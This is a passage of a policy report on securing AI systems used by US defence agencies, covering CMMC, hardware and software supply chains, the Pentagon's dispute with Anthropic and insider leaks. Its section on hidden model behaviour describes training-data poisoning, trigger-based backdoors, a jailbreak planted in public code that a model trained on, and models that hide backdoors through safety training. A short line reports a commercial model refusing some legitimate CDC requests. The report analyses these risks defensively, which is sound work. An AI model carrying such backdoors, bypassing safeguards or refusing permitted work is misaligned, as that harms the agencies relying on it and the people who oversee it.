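The requirements also apply to subcontractors that hold the same information. The Pentagon planned to introduce the checks over three years, according to SecurityWeek and *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

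| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Outside assessment at Level 2 for new contracts | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | On hold |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered contracts | On hold |

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended CMMC Phase II and set up a task force to review the programme. Contracting officers have to remove outside and government-led assessments from current solicitations and contracts, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The 110 requirements still apply. Jenner & Block, another law firm, notes in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that a company that misreports its compliance risks a fraud case under the False Claims Act.

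Officials gave a shortage of assessors as one reason for the suspension. By August 2026, about 2,000 firms had a Level 2 certificate and there were more than 110 assessment companies, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits them. Infonaligy (2026), an IT company that sells compliance services, cites an estimate that 76,598 firms will need the certificate, so fewer than 3% of them had one. If the number of assessment companies had stayed the same, each would have had to certify about 25 firms a month to cover the rest by November 2028. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon had no plan for such a shortage.

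Self-assessment is cheaper but less convincing. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' average scores reached a record high in August 2026 while contractors doubted that the scores were accurate. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but it admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice run and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff who report a gap are often reporting on their own work.

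The review hasn't settled what will follow the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that the department had received more than 1,100 responses from industry and that over half backed the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Davies wants a scheme that depends less on checks at a single point in time. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, lists a narrower restart of Phase II among the options and notes that the department had approved none of them. Courts could also intervene if they accept the argument, made in a Lawfare analysis, that the Pentagon cannot lawfully suspend a regulation by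 memo.

### What the rules leave out

CMMC would not have caught either failure above. It checks how contractors protect government information on their own networks, while a cloud company that sells to the Pentagon goes through a separate approval based on Impact Levels. The Mythos vendor was handling a private company's model, so according to public accounts it had no government information to protect.

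The same gap applies to AI companies generally. Weights trained on a company's own data are not CUI, so a firm could earn a perfect score on a Level 2 assessment and still guard its models badly. If a contractor trained a model further on CUI, the model would presumably need the same protection as the CUI itself. NIST SP 800-171 is meant to protect confidentiality, so it does much less against an attacker who wants to alter a model's answers or stop the service.

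Firms can narrow the check further by keeping CUI in a separate part of their network, as The Cyber AB did. This is sensible and saves money, but the certificate then covers only that part. If an evaluator tests a model from a laptop outside that part, the assessor has not checked the laptop.

### Would stricter access have helped?

Of the four usual remedies, only one would clearly have helped in both cases, and it is the most expensive.

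**Government-issued devices.** Managed laptops would have done little to make the digital escort arrangement safer. Any harmful command would have come from a person in China through a chat window, and the escort would have typed it on the approved machine. Device restrictions would have done more against the Mythos group. If Anthropic's vendor had accepted connections only from devices it had issued and enrolled, a copied key would not have worked on anyone else's computer. The contractor could still have let friends use the issued laptop, but a group could hardly have shared the model that way for two weeks.

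**Requiring all work to be done on site** would have prevented both cases. Engineers in China could not have maintained a cloud if the work had to be done from a controlled room in the United States, and a labelling contractor could not have shared a model that was available only in such a room. Classified networks already work roughly like this. It would be expensive for unclassified systems, because the provider would need qualified people near every site at all hours, or a few secure offices from which they could reach many sites.

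Microsoft had escorts supervising sessions, but they didn't understand the system well enough to question commands before running them. For Mythos, having people supervise every contractor would be impractical, but automatic monitoring could have flagged a data-labelling account that started using a restricted model.

Access that expires after each job protects well against stolen accounts. A contractor who does 40 two-hour jobs a year needs access for 80 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a stolen password would be useless more than 99% of the time. Expiring access would not have solved the problem with the escorts, because an engineer who wanted to cause harm could do so during an approved job. In the Mythos case, a one-day key might have cut two weeks of use to a day, unless the contractor inside kept renewing it.

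This list omits the easiest fix for the Mythos incident, which is to limit a vendor's keys to the models its staff are working on. The group would have reached nothing new if the vendor's keys had been limited this way. This applies the need-to-know rule to software, and it mostly requires a company to keep its permissions up to date.

### The contractors' objection

Contractors argue that strict rules drive away the people and firms the government needs. The US Small Business Administration welcomed the suspension of Phase II (SBA, 2026). It estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessor and $388,600 with self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The agency says these burdens have led many small contractors to leave defence work or consider leaving.

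On those figures, dropping the outside assessor saves about a third of the cost. The rest goes on meeting and documenting requirements that were already in the contracts. According to Hive Systems, respondents to the Pentagon's review often blamed software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and doubt about which information they had to protect. Clearer marking of CUI might therefore help small firms more than fewer inspections would. The Cyber AB says about 80% of the assessment companies are small businesses that met the same 110 requirements, though it acknowledges that some candidates failed.

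The objection is stronger for personnel rules than for paperwork. Few people can trace a fault in a frontier model's servers, and fewer also hold a top secret clearance. AI companies recruit worldwide, so a citizenship rule excludes some of the engineers who know a model best. A site that can't quickly get someone both qualified and cleared may wait days for a repair, or give the job to someone cleared but unqualified.

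Microsoft's experience supports both sides. It told the Pentagon that staffing the cloud with US citizens would cost too much, yet it withdrew its engineers in China within weeks of bad publicity, so the old arrangement was less necessary than it had seemed. But the escort system grew out of a strict rule. The Pentagon required citizenship and clearance, then accepted a supplier that did not want to pay for skilled people who had both. The supplier met the rule with escorts paid $18 an hour who lacked the skills to do the job.

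## How are chips, software and models checked before they enter?

Nobody at a government site sees the chips it uses being made or the models it uses being trained. Staff receive a finished product and have to decide whether to trust it, whereas Microsoft's escorts could at least see each command before they typed it.

Checks can usually confirm that a delivery is what the supplier sent. It is harder to tell whether the product was sound when it left the supplier, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do this for AI models. RAND also scored suppliers as the weakest point against an ordinary intelligence agency, so attackers have good reason to go through them.

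### Chips

NVIDIA designs its AI chips in the United States, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and companies such as HPE build them into servers. Someone could alter a part or substitute a fake at any of these stages or in transit.

Counterfeits are the best documented problem, and the motive is usually money. In May 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling old or low-grade network devices that counterfeiters in China had altered to look like new Cisco products. The Justice Department said that some of the devices had reached systems supporting American combat aircraft. The failure was in purchasing, because buyers had gone outside Cisco's authorised resellers.

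Thiergart and colleagues want critical hardware to undergo X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before first use and periodically afterwards. They would also test a sample of AI chips to confirm that the security features work, for example, that a chip rejects firmware (its built-in control software) that the maker has not signed.

These methods are good at finding fakes, relabelled parts and added components, but poor at finding a small change to the circuits of a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Electrical tests mostly check that the chip does what it should, so a chip could pass them all and still behave differently under a condition nobody thought to test. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection, so they want chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards.

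Sampling also has limits. Testing a handful of chips will reveal a batch that is entirely fake, but a few altered chips are easy to miss. If an attacker has altered 10 chips in a delivery of 2,500, a random test of 50 has about an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and the site would have to test about 650 to have a 95% chance. Some of the most revealing tests also destroy the chip.

### SolarWinds

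SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps administrators monitor their networks. Hackers broke into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion and hid their own code in updates released from March 2020. The US government later identified the hackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the hackers had changed the software before the company signed it.

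The hackers followed up on fewer than one in a hundred of these customers. In February 2021 the White House said they had compromised nine federal agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Justice and Energy departments, and about 100 companies. The Energy Department, whose nuclear security agency oversees Los Alamos, said the malicious code had reached only its business networks. The security company FireEye, rather than any of the agencies, discovered the intrusion in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

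SolarWinds had failed to protect its build system, and its customers had treated a valid signature as proof that the contents were safe. Many had also given Orion broad access to their networks, because a monitoring tool needs it. The government ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software immediately. In May 2021 President Biden ordered new security rules for companies that sell software to the government, including a requirement to list the components in each product. Such a list is useful, but it would not have exposed this attack, because the malicious code was inside SolarWinds' own product.

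An isolated network that installed the update would have received the same code, but the hackers would have had great difficulty contacting that network. The air gap would therefore have protected the network's secrets better than its integrity.

### LiteLLM

AI software depends heavily on free packages that small teams maintain. One of them, LiteLLM, lets a program send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. In March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions that collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them. They had first compromised a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases, which let them publish under the project's name. The public index that distributes the package withdrew both versions within hours.

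Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data written by experts, said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the tampered free package. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The group that got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model the following month reportedly used information from a leak at Mercor, probably from the same incident, to help find the model.

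Organisations could have avoided the tampered versions by waiting a few days before installing new releases, or by installing only from an internal store of packages that staff had checked. A three-day wait would still leave time to meet RAND's seven-day limit for critical security fixes. Small AI suppliers are less likely than classified sites to have such a store, and they often hold keys to larger companies' systems.

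### Hidden behaviour in a model

A model's weights are harder to check than software because they contain no instructions that a person can read. If some of the training data pairs an unusual phrase with a harmful response, the model can learn to give that response when the phrase appears.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal most sabotage. A consistent political slant would also be fairly easy to detect. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model behaves normally until it meets a trigger. Their worst case is a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that current models could not yet do this but might before long.

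Poisoning a model can take little data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Anthropic researchers created a backdoor with 250 malicious documents, and the number needed did not grow with model size between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Frontier models are far larger, so the result may not carry over exactly. But a separate study of 24 models found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, later trained on it. The text let users get around the model's safety limits.

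Reviewers are unlikely to find so few documents by reading a sample of the training data. If 250 are spread among 500 million, a reviewer who reads 100,000 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing even one, and would still have to recognise it.

Testing the finished model can also miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves on one request in a million, a test of 100,000 varied questions has about a 10% chance of including such a request, but a service that handles 50 million requests would receive about 50 of them. An attacker can make detection much less likely by using a secret phrase as the trigger, because no tester would happen to type it.

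Removing the behaviour is also difficult. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one method taught the model to hide it better.

Testers are better at finding a model's hidden aims when they have more access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The study tested only one planted aim, and a state would presumably hide its work more carefully.

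Court records describe Pentagon testers giving Anthropic's models prompts that resembled real work and comparing the answers with those of other models and people. This is a sensible way to judge quality, but it leaves testers closer to the position of the team that failed. To have a better chance of finding a backdoor, a government would need access to the weights and some of the developer's training records, which developers guard closely.

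Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence: securing the systems developers use to train models, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring the model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. They call all four significantly underdeveloped. Monitoring in use seems the most practical for a government site because it does not need the developer's help. It might stop an agent from sending files where it shouldn't, but it would be much less likely to detect a slightly slanted summary.

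### What the supplier rules ask for

NIST SP 800-161 is the US government's main guide to managing cybersecurity risks from suppliers. Most of the supplier controls in Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard are based on it. An organisation following these controls keeps a list of its direct suppliers, what each one provides and how much damage its failure would do. It assesses all suppliers continuously against the same criteria, and its contracts extend the security requirements to subcontractors.

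| Safeguard | What it helps with | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| List of suppliers, ranked by importance | Deciding whom to check most closely | Firms further down the chain |
| Security terms that bind subcontractors | Weak firms further down the chain | Firms that misreport their compliance |
| Inventory of parts and software components | Finding a component quickly once it is known to be bad | Code hidden in a supplier's own product, as at SolarWinds |
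| Signed software | Changes made after release | Changes made before the supplier signs |
| Inspection of hardware | Fakes and added parts | Small changes inside a chip |
| More than one supplier | The failure or compromise of one company | A weakness in something they all use |
| Quarantine and screening of incoming data | Known kinds of attack | New attacks by capable opponents |
| Building critical parts in-house | Dependence on an untrustworthy supplier | Mistakes and insiders |

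The Standard treats outside data like any other supply. This includes prompts, code, images and audio as well as training material, with the strictest screening for training data and code that runs infrastructure. Screening combines the separate holding area, automatic detectors and human review described in section 3, although an organisation may have people review only a sample of what the detectors flag. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection "an open research problem". They say that fully addressing the threat will take breakthroughs, and they list whether these will happen as an open question.

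More secure chips need the longest lead time. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, prove their identity before receiving anything sensitive, and run only signed code. Current commercial chips do some of this, but makers generally don't design them to resist physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, and customers can't influence a chip's design once it is finished. A single government site has little influence over NVIDIA's plans, so the government would probably have to ask as one buyer, perhaps together with the AI companies.

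Supplier lists, contract terms and signature checks can start much sooner, but the supplier controls also take a long time to put fully in place, which is why the Standard includes them. Finding a second supplier can be quick for network equipment but close to impossible for the best AI chips. Where the market offers no real choice, Thiergart and colleagues ask for other safeguards to compensate.

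Other specialists also consider hardware important. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and research to rank what AI security needs most. Encrypting data while a chip works on it ranked fourth, audits of AI companies and systems seventh, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for model weights eighth. The paper discloses that Gekker's employer, Irregular, sells such audits.

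### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Everything so far assumes that an outsider tampers with a supplier's product. In March 2026 the Pentagon treated the supplier itself as the risk.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

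In autumn 2025 the department said that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He made it formally on 3 March under two laws. Two days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

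These facts come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treats most of them as undisputed.

Much of the dispute was about policy. Hegseth argued that the law already limits what the military may do and that a company should not also have a veto. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Someone could agree with either side without believing Claude was insecure, and the department was always free to buy from another company.

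Emil Michael, the official who was also negotiating the contract, made the security argument in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which would leave the department dependent on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He added that Anthropic had sought an approval role in operations and had questioned one use of its technology. Michael later explained that by an approval role he meant Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its two limits if the department called for permission.

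Anthropic's head of public sector said in a sworn declaration that the company cannot view, change or shut down a model once the department or its contractor has it. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the cloud provider and the department test before use. The government did not dispute this account in the California case. By late March it was arguing about future deliveries instead, and its lawyers later warned that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" version.

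### Who can change a model after delivery?

Anthropic does not appear to have had unusual control over its model, judging by a comparison of the public descriptions with the terms OpenAI has published for its own classified deployment, though the dispute can give that impression.

| | Claude Gov, according to the California record | OpenAI's classified deployment, according to its published terms |
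|---|---|---|
| Filters around the model | A monitor that scores prompts but cannot block anything | Software that screens for forbidden uses |
| Who runs the filters | Not stated, but Anthropic cannot see the scores | OpenAI, which also updates them |
| Company sight of prompts | None | Not settled by the terms |
| Limits on use | A contract that Anthropic cannot enforce technically | A contract, with filters to help check compliance |

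On these descriptions, OpenAI has more influence over its deployment after delivery than Anthropic had. The Pentagon agreed to the arrangement and cleared the engineers, so this doesn't make OpenAI a threat. But a general rule against vendors who can affect a running system would affect OpenAI's deployment before Claude Gov. Cloud operators, integrators and the government's own administrators also control the servers, instructions and documents that any model depends on.

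The government's worry about new versions is more serious. A developer that wanted to plant hidden behaviour would do it during training, before anyone else had the model, and the evidence above suggests that the department's tests might miss it. Training also builds in choices that a developer makes openly. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

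However, this risk applies to every company that supplies a closed model, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The remaining question was whether the government could trust the supplier. A public refusal to accept contract terms is weak evidence that a company would secretly sabotage its own product, though a government might still reasonably prefer a supplier it isn't in a dispute with.

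### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August a California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The 2010 law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at open disagreement about a contract.

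She also found procedural faults. The department's rules require its under secretary for intelligence, not the official handling the negotiation, to assess the risk. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered milder measures, which the law requires. The government's conduct also did not fit its stated fear. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael told Anthropic's chief executive that "we are very close here" on a contract, and officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos.

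SiliconANGLE reported that the ruling did not end the ban, because the other designation rested on a 2018 law that only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit could review. In an *Order* (2026) of 8 April, three of that court's judges had already refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. They gave great weight to the military's choice of supplier during an active conflict. They also noted that the department relied on regular updates to Claude, and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

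On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and accepted the department's conclusion that continuing to build Claude into its information systems posed a national security risk that the law covers (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

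The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system, and much of the case depended on what that word means. The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling a system, with or without bad intent. On this reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile parties. She warned that a contractor would now count as a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable.

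CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in the case, argues that this turns the law into a tool for pressuring suppliers. Security officers also learn less about what to look for from a label that covers both foreign saboteurs and companies with awkward licence terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that American companies could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not yet decided by then, so the September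 ruling stood.

### Replacing Claude

Some civilian agencies removed Claude within days of the president's order. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended Anthropic's models immediately, and the Treasury had removed them all by the end of the following week.

When the 180-day deadline arrived on 1 September, about a tenth of the work on the classified networks still had to move. Officials expected to finish by October.

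The civilian agencies had mostly used Claude as a separate service that an administrator could switch off. On the classified side, contractors had built it into other systems, such as Maven. The department also didn't have a full set of replacements ready, since it announced its agreements with eight other companies two months after the ban.

Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it a security risk. Cutting off a system that troops were using would have been dangerous too, so the delay doesn't prove that the fear was insincere. But it does show that if the department had discovered real sabotage in March, it would have had to choose between running a compromised model and working without one.

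Having several suppliers makes that choice easier only if another model is already approved, connected and familiar to its users. Keeping a second model ready means paying for capacity that may sit idle, in a department that says it is short of computing power. Staff must also check weights, patches and engineers from several companies instead of one.

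## What do past leaks show about people with authorised access?

Every extra supplier brings engineers and administrators who need legitimate access. Guards, data diodes and encrypted links do little to stop someone whose job is behind them. RAND's experts estimated that an ordinary intelligence agency would have a 60–80% chance of making progress through bribery, one of their highest estimates outside the supply chain.

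Definitions of an insider differ on whether they include people who cause harm by accident. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on AI systems as insiders, limits the term to people who break the trust placed in them and may cause harm by doing so. The usual official definition, as Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* explains, also covers harm caused by carelessness or mistake. Someone who sells secrets fits both definitions, but a colleague who leaves a classified terminal unlocked fits only the official one.

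The best-known American leakers are Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of files in 2010, and Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who gave secret documents to journalists in 2013. Jack Teixeira's leak, which ended in 2023, is more useful for defenders to study because investigators published a detailed account of what his colleagues saw and how they responded.

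### The airman at Otis

Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained classified computers for an intelligence wing at Otis air base. He passed the background check for top secret compartmented information in June 2021. His job required an account on JWICS, the top secret network, and the account also let him read the intelligence stored there.

Jack Teixeira, a US Air National Guardsman, began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, in January or February 2022. At first he retyped it. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), he became worried that someone would notice him transcribing at work, so around January 2023 he began taking documents home to photograph. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, after 14 or 15 months of leaks.

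Teixeira's leak involved hundreds of searches unrelated to his duties and images of hundreds of documents, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him that November. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress friends on the internet. Checks for debts or foreign contacts would be unlikely to detect that motive.

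His colleagues noticed him four times.

| Date | What they saw | What supervisors did | What security officials heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Teixeira reading intelligence on top secret sites | Nothing in writing | Nothing |
| 15 September 2022 | Reading it again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop, and wrote a memo | Nothing |
| 25 October 2022 | Detailed questions at a briefing, and answers that drew on material he should not have read | Ordered him to stop, and wrote a memo | Nothing |
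| 30 January 2023 | Reading intelligence again | Wrote a memo and told squadron leaders about three of the four incidents | A much milder version, without the memos |

Nobody checked what was on the sticky note or whether he shredded it. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people deliberately failed to report him, although they knew they had to, and that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The September incident happened 210 days before the arrest and about four months before he started photographing documents. If someone had reported him that month, he would probably have lost his access before he took the first picture.

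Some of those who kept quiet feared that security officials might "overreact". Their silence reflects poor incentives as much as poor character. If the only response to a worry could end a colleague's career, people will wait until they are sure, and by then the documents have leaked. The discipline system made this worse. Teixeira was serving on federal orders, so his supervisors had to clear any formal punishment with a squadron in Maryland, and some witnesses said this delay encouraged supervisors to write informal memos instead.

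The wing had also made snooping easy. It encouraged its IT staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, which made it less clear what they needed to know. Many people at the wing believed that a clearance and an account entitled them to read anything on JWICS. At night, three-person crews were sometimes alone in the building, mainly to watch the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones. A crew member could work unsupervised for hours, and no system monitored what anyone printed.

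The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from staff sergeant to colonel, after Jack Teixeira's leak, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that the commander of his wing lost his post and that other units were still carrying out the intelligence group's mission eight months after his arrest. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison* reported that the judge told Teixeira at sentencing it was "truly unfortunate" that others had not done more to stop him.

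### Which warnings deserve a response?

Colleagues do not always notice warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. The sample leaves out people who were never caught, who may have behaved more discreetly.

Ana Montes leaked secrets for much longer than Teixeira did. Sella Nevo of RAND described her case to Rodriguez and Harris. While working in a clerical job at the Justice Department, she spoke openly against American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence heard about her and recruited her. From 1985 to 2001 she passed on secrets from inside the US intelligence community, including the identities of undercover officers. Her opinions were not misconduct, and an agency that treated unpopular opinions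 as misconduct would lose many honest people.

The first response to a report should be mild because most reports will probably concern honest staff. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people have access and ten of them are leaking. If colleagues report odd behaviour by four of the leakers and 2% of the honest staff in a year, there would be about 2,000 reports, and only about one in 500 would concern a leaker. Suspending everyone reported would be unreasonable and would discourage reporting. Checking their logs is more practical and would have been enough in Teixeira's case, since his searches had nothing to do with his work.

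Mild responses to small lapses also make staff harder to recruit. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that intelligence services rarely start with a large bribe. They tend to offer a story that fits what the person already believes, ask for small favours, and later use those favours as leverage. An employee who can admit a small lapse without severe punishment is harder to blackmail over it.

### Insider threat programmes and continuous vetting

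President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in 2011, after Manning's leak. It requires every agency that handles classified information to run an insider threat programme. Under the accompanying policy, each agency must put a senior official in charge of the programme, monitor what individuals do on its classified computers, train staff to recognise warning signs, and assess its own performance. It must also bring together information from offices, such as security and personnel, that would not otherwise share it.

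The Air Force had an insider threat programme when Teixeira was leaking. Its hub collects warning signs from computer monitoring, law enforcement, personnel files, medical and legal offices and commanders. But an airman's concern reaches the hub only after passing through the security offices of the wing and then the command above it. Teixeira's unit held back the important information at the first step, so the hub had little to analyse.

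After the arrest, inspectors assessing how well the wing's security worked met 199 of its members, 80% of whom thought the security training was ineffective. Many wanted it taught through group discussions with practical exercises instead of on the annual training day, where it competed with many other compulsory subjects. People described following each other through secure doors without showing a badge and trusting coworkers without checking what they were entitled to see.

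Inspectors rated the wing's intelligence oversight programme compliant, although many members of the intelligence group had not finished the training for it. The wing's own inspection data had shown problems since 2020, and its leaders had not fixed them. An auditor who checked only that the required programmes existed would have given the wing a reasonable mark, much as defence contractors can rate themselves too highly in self-assessments.

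Vetting has changed more than the programmes have. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes a reform of federal background checks that began in 2018. The reform first reduced a backlog of investigations. It also introduced continuous vetting, with automated checks of criminal, financial and other records throughout a person's career. Previously, an investigator might re-examine someone only after five or ten years.

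Continuous vetting should catch an arrest or a sudden debt much sooner. It would have done little about Teixeira, because the evidence against him was in his squadron's memos and not in any outside database. The officials who granted his clearance had weighed some negative information from his original background check and approved him, but they sent his wing only the favourable result. If the wing had known about that information, it might have acted sooner on what it saw. The drawback of sharing such details is that supervisors would learn about old problems the government had already decided to overlook.

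The Pentagon's review after the Discord leak led to the order for phone detectors in secure rooms, and MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report* described steps to tighten access to classified data across the Air Force. The detectors are worth having for other reasons, but they would not have caught Teixeira taking his photographs, because he took them at home. Print logs, bag searches and an account limited to maintenance would have addressed the leak more directly.

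### Need to know when software does the searching

Teixeira had to find documents one search at a time. An AI model connected to a document store can run dozens of searches for one question and return a summary in seconds. Analysts want it for that reason, but it would give the same help to an employee searching out of curiosity.

The Air Force Inspector General's criticism of the need-to-know rule applies even more strongly to AI. Under a 1995 executive order, need to know is decided by the person who holds the information, who must judge whether the recipient's work requires it before sharing it. That suited paper documents, but the inspector general found it insufficient now that people can look up so much for themselves, and noted that the rules for top secret compartmented information also forbid people to acquire what their duties do not require. When a model fetches the documents,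 no human holder makes that decision, and the user may not know which files the model has opened.

The application around the model therefore has to decide what each user may see, and it can do so in two ways. In the weaker design, the search software can read everything, and the model has instructions to withhold what the user should not see. A cleverly worded question or an ordinary model error can defeat those instructions. In the stronger design, the application searches with the user's own permissions, so forbidden documents never reach the model. It has to check those permissions for every answer because people change jobs and lose access. It also has to check saved conversations, which may contain material the user could read last month but not today.

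Even a model that respected Teixeira's permissions would have summarised the intelligence pages for him, because his account could open them. According to the inspector general, IT staff need to maintain systems but not read their contents, so permissions have to separate the two. Agencies have had this problem with search engines for years, but loose permissions matter more once software can use all of them at once.

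Permission checks on individual documents also do not prevent someone from combining them to learn something more sensitive. A person may be allowed to read each of forty reports that together reveal more than any one of them, such as a pattern in where an agency is looking. Human analysts can create the same problem when they write summaries, but they are trained to classify what they write, and they write slowly enough for someone to review it.

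AI could also make an insider easier to spot. The application can log every question in plain language, which reveals more about someone's purpose than a list of web pages. A night-shift technician who keeps asking about troop movements would stand out. The logs have to be stored where the system's own administrators cannot read or edit them. Otherwise, people with Teixeira's old job could read a record of everything the agency is worried about. Someone also has to review the alarms. On a service with half a million daily users, a monitor that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce 500 false alarms a day.

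### Training a model on secrets

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train models on classified data. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and tests with unclassified data would come first. According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, the companies would build separate versions of their models for military use. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the MIT Technology Review article's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models.

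Until then, models on classified networks had read secret documents to answer questions but had not been trained on them. A stored document has an owner, a classification and a list of people who may open it. Training spreads the document's contents across many of the model's weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. No part of the model corresponds to that document, so the application has nothing to check against a user's permissions, and an official who later decides to restrict a report further cannot simply remove it from the model.

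To be safe, everyone who uses a model should be entitled to see everything in its training data. This is easy when the model is trained on material that a whole secret network already shares. It is impractical for the most closely held intelligence, which agencies divide into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. With only ten compartments, people could hold 1,023 different combinations of access, and no agency is going to train 1,023 models. It would be more practical to train on widely shared material and keep compartmented documents in a store where the application can check permissions.

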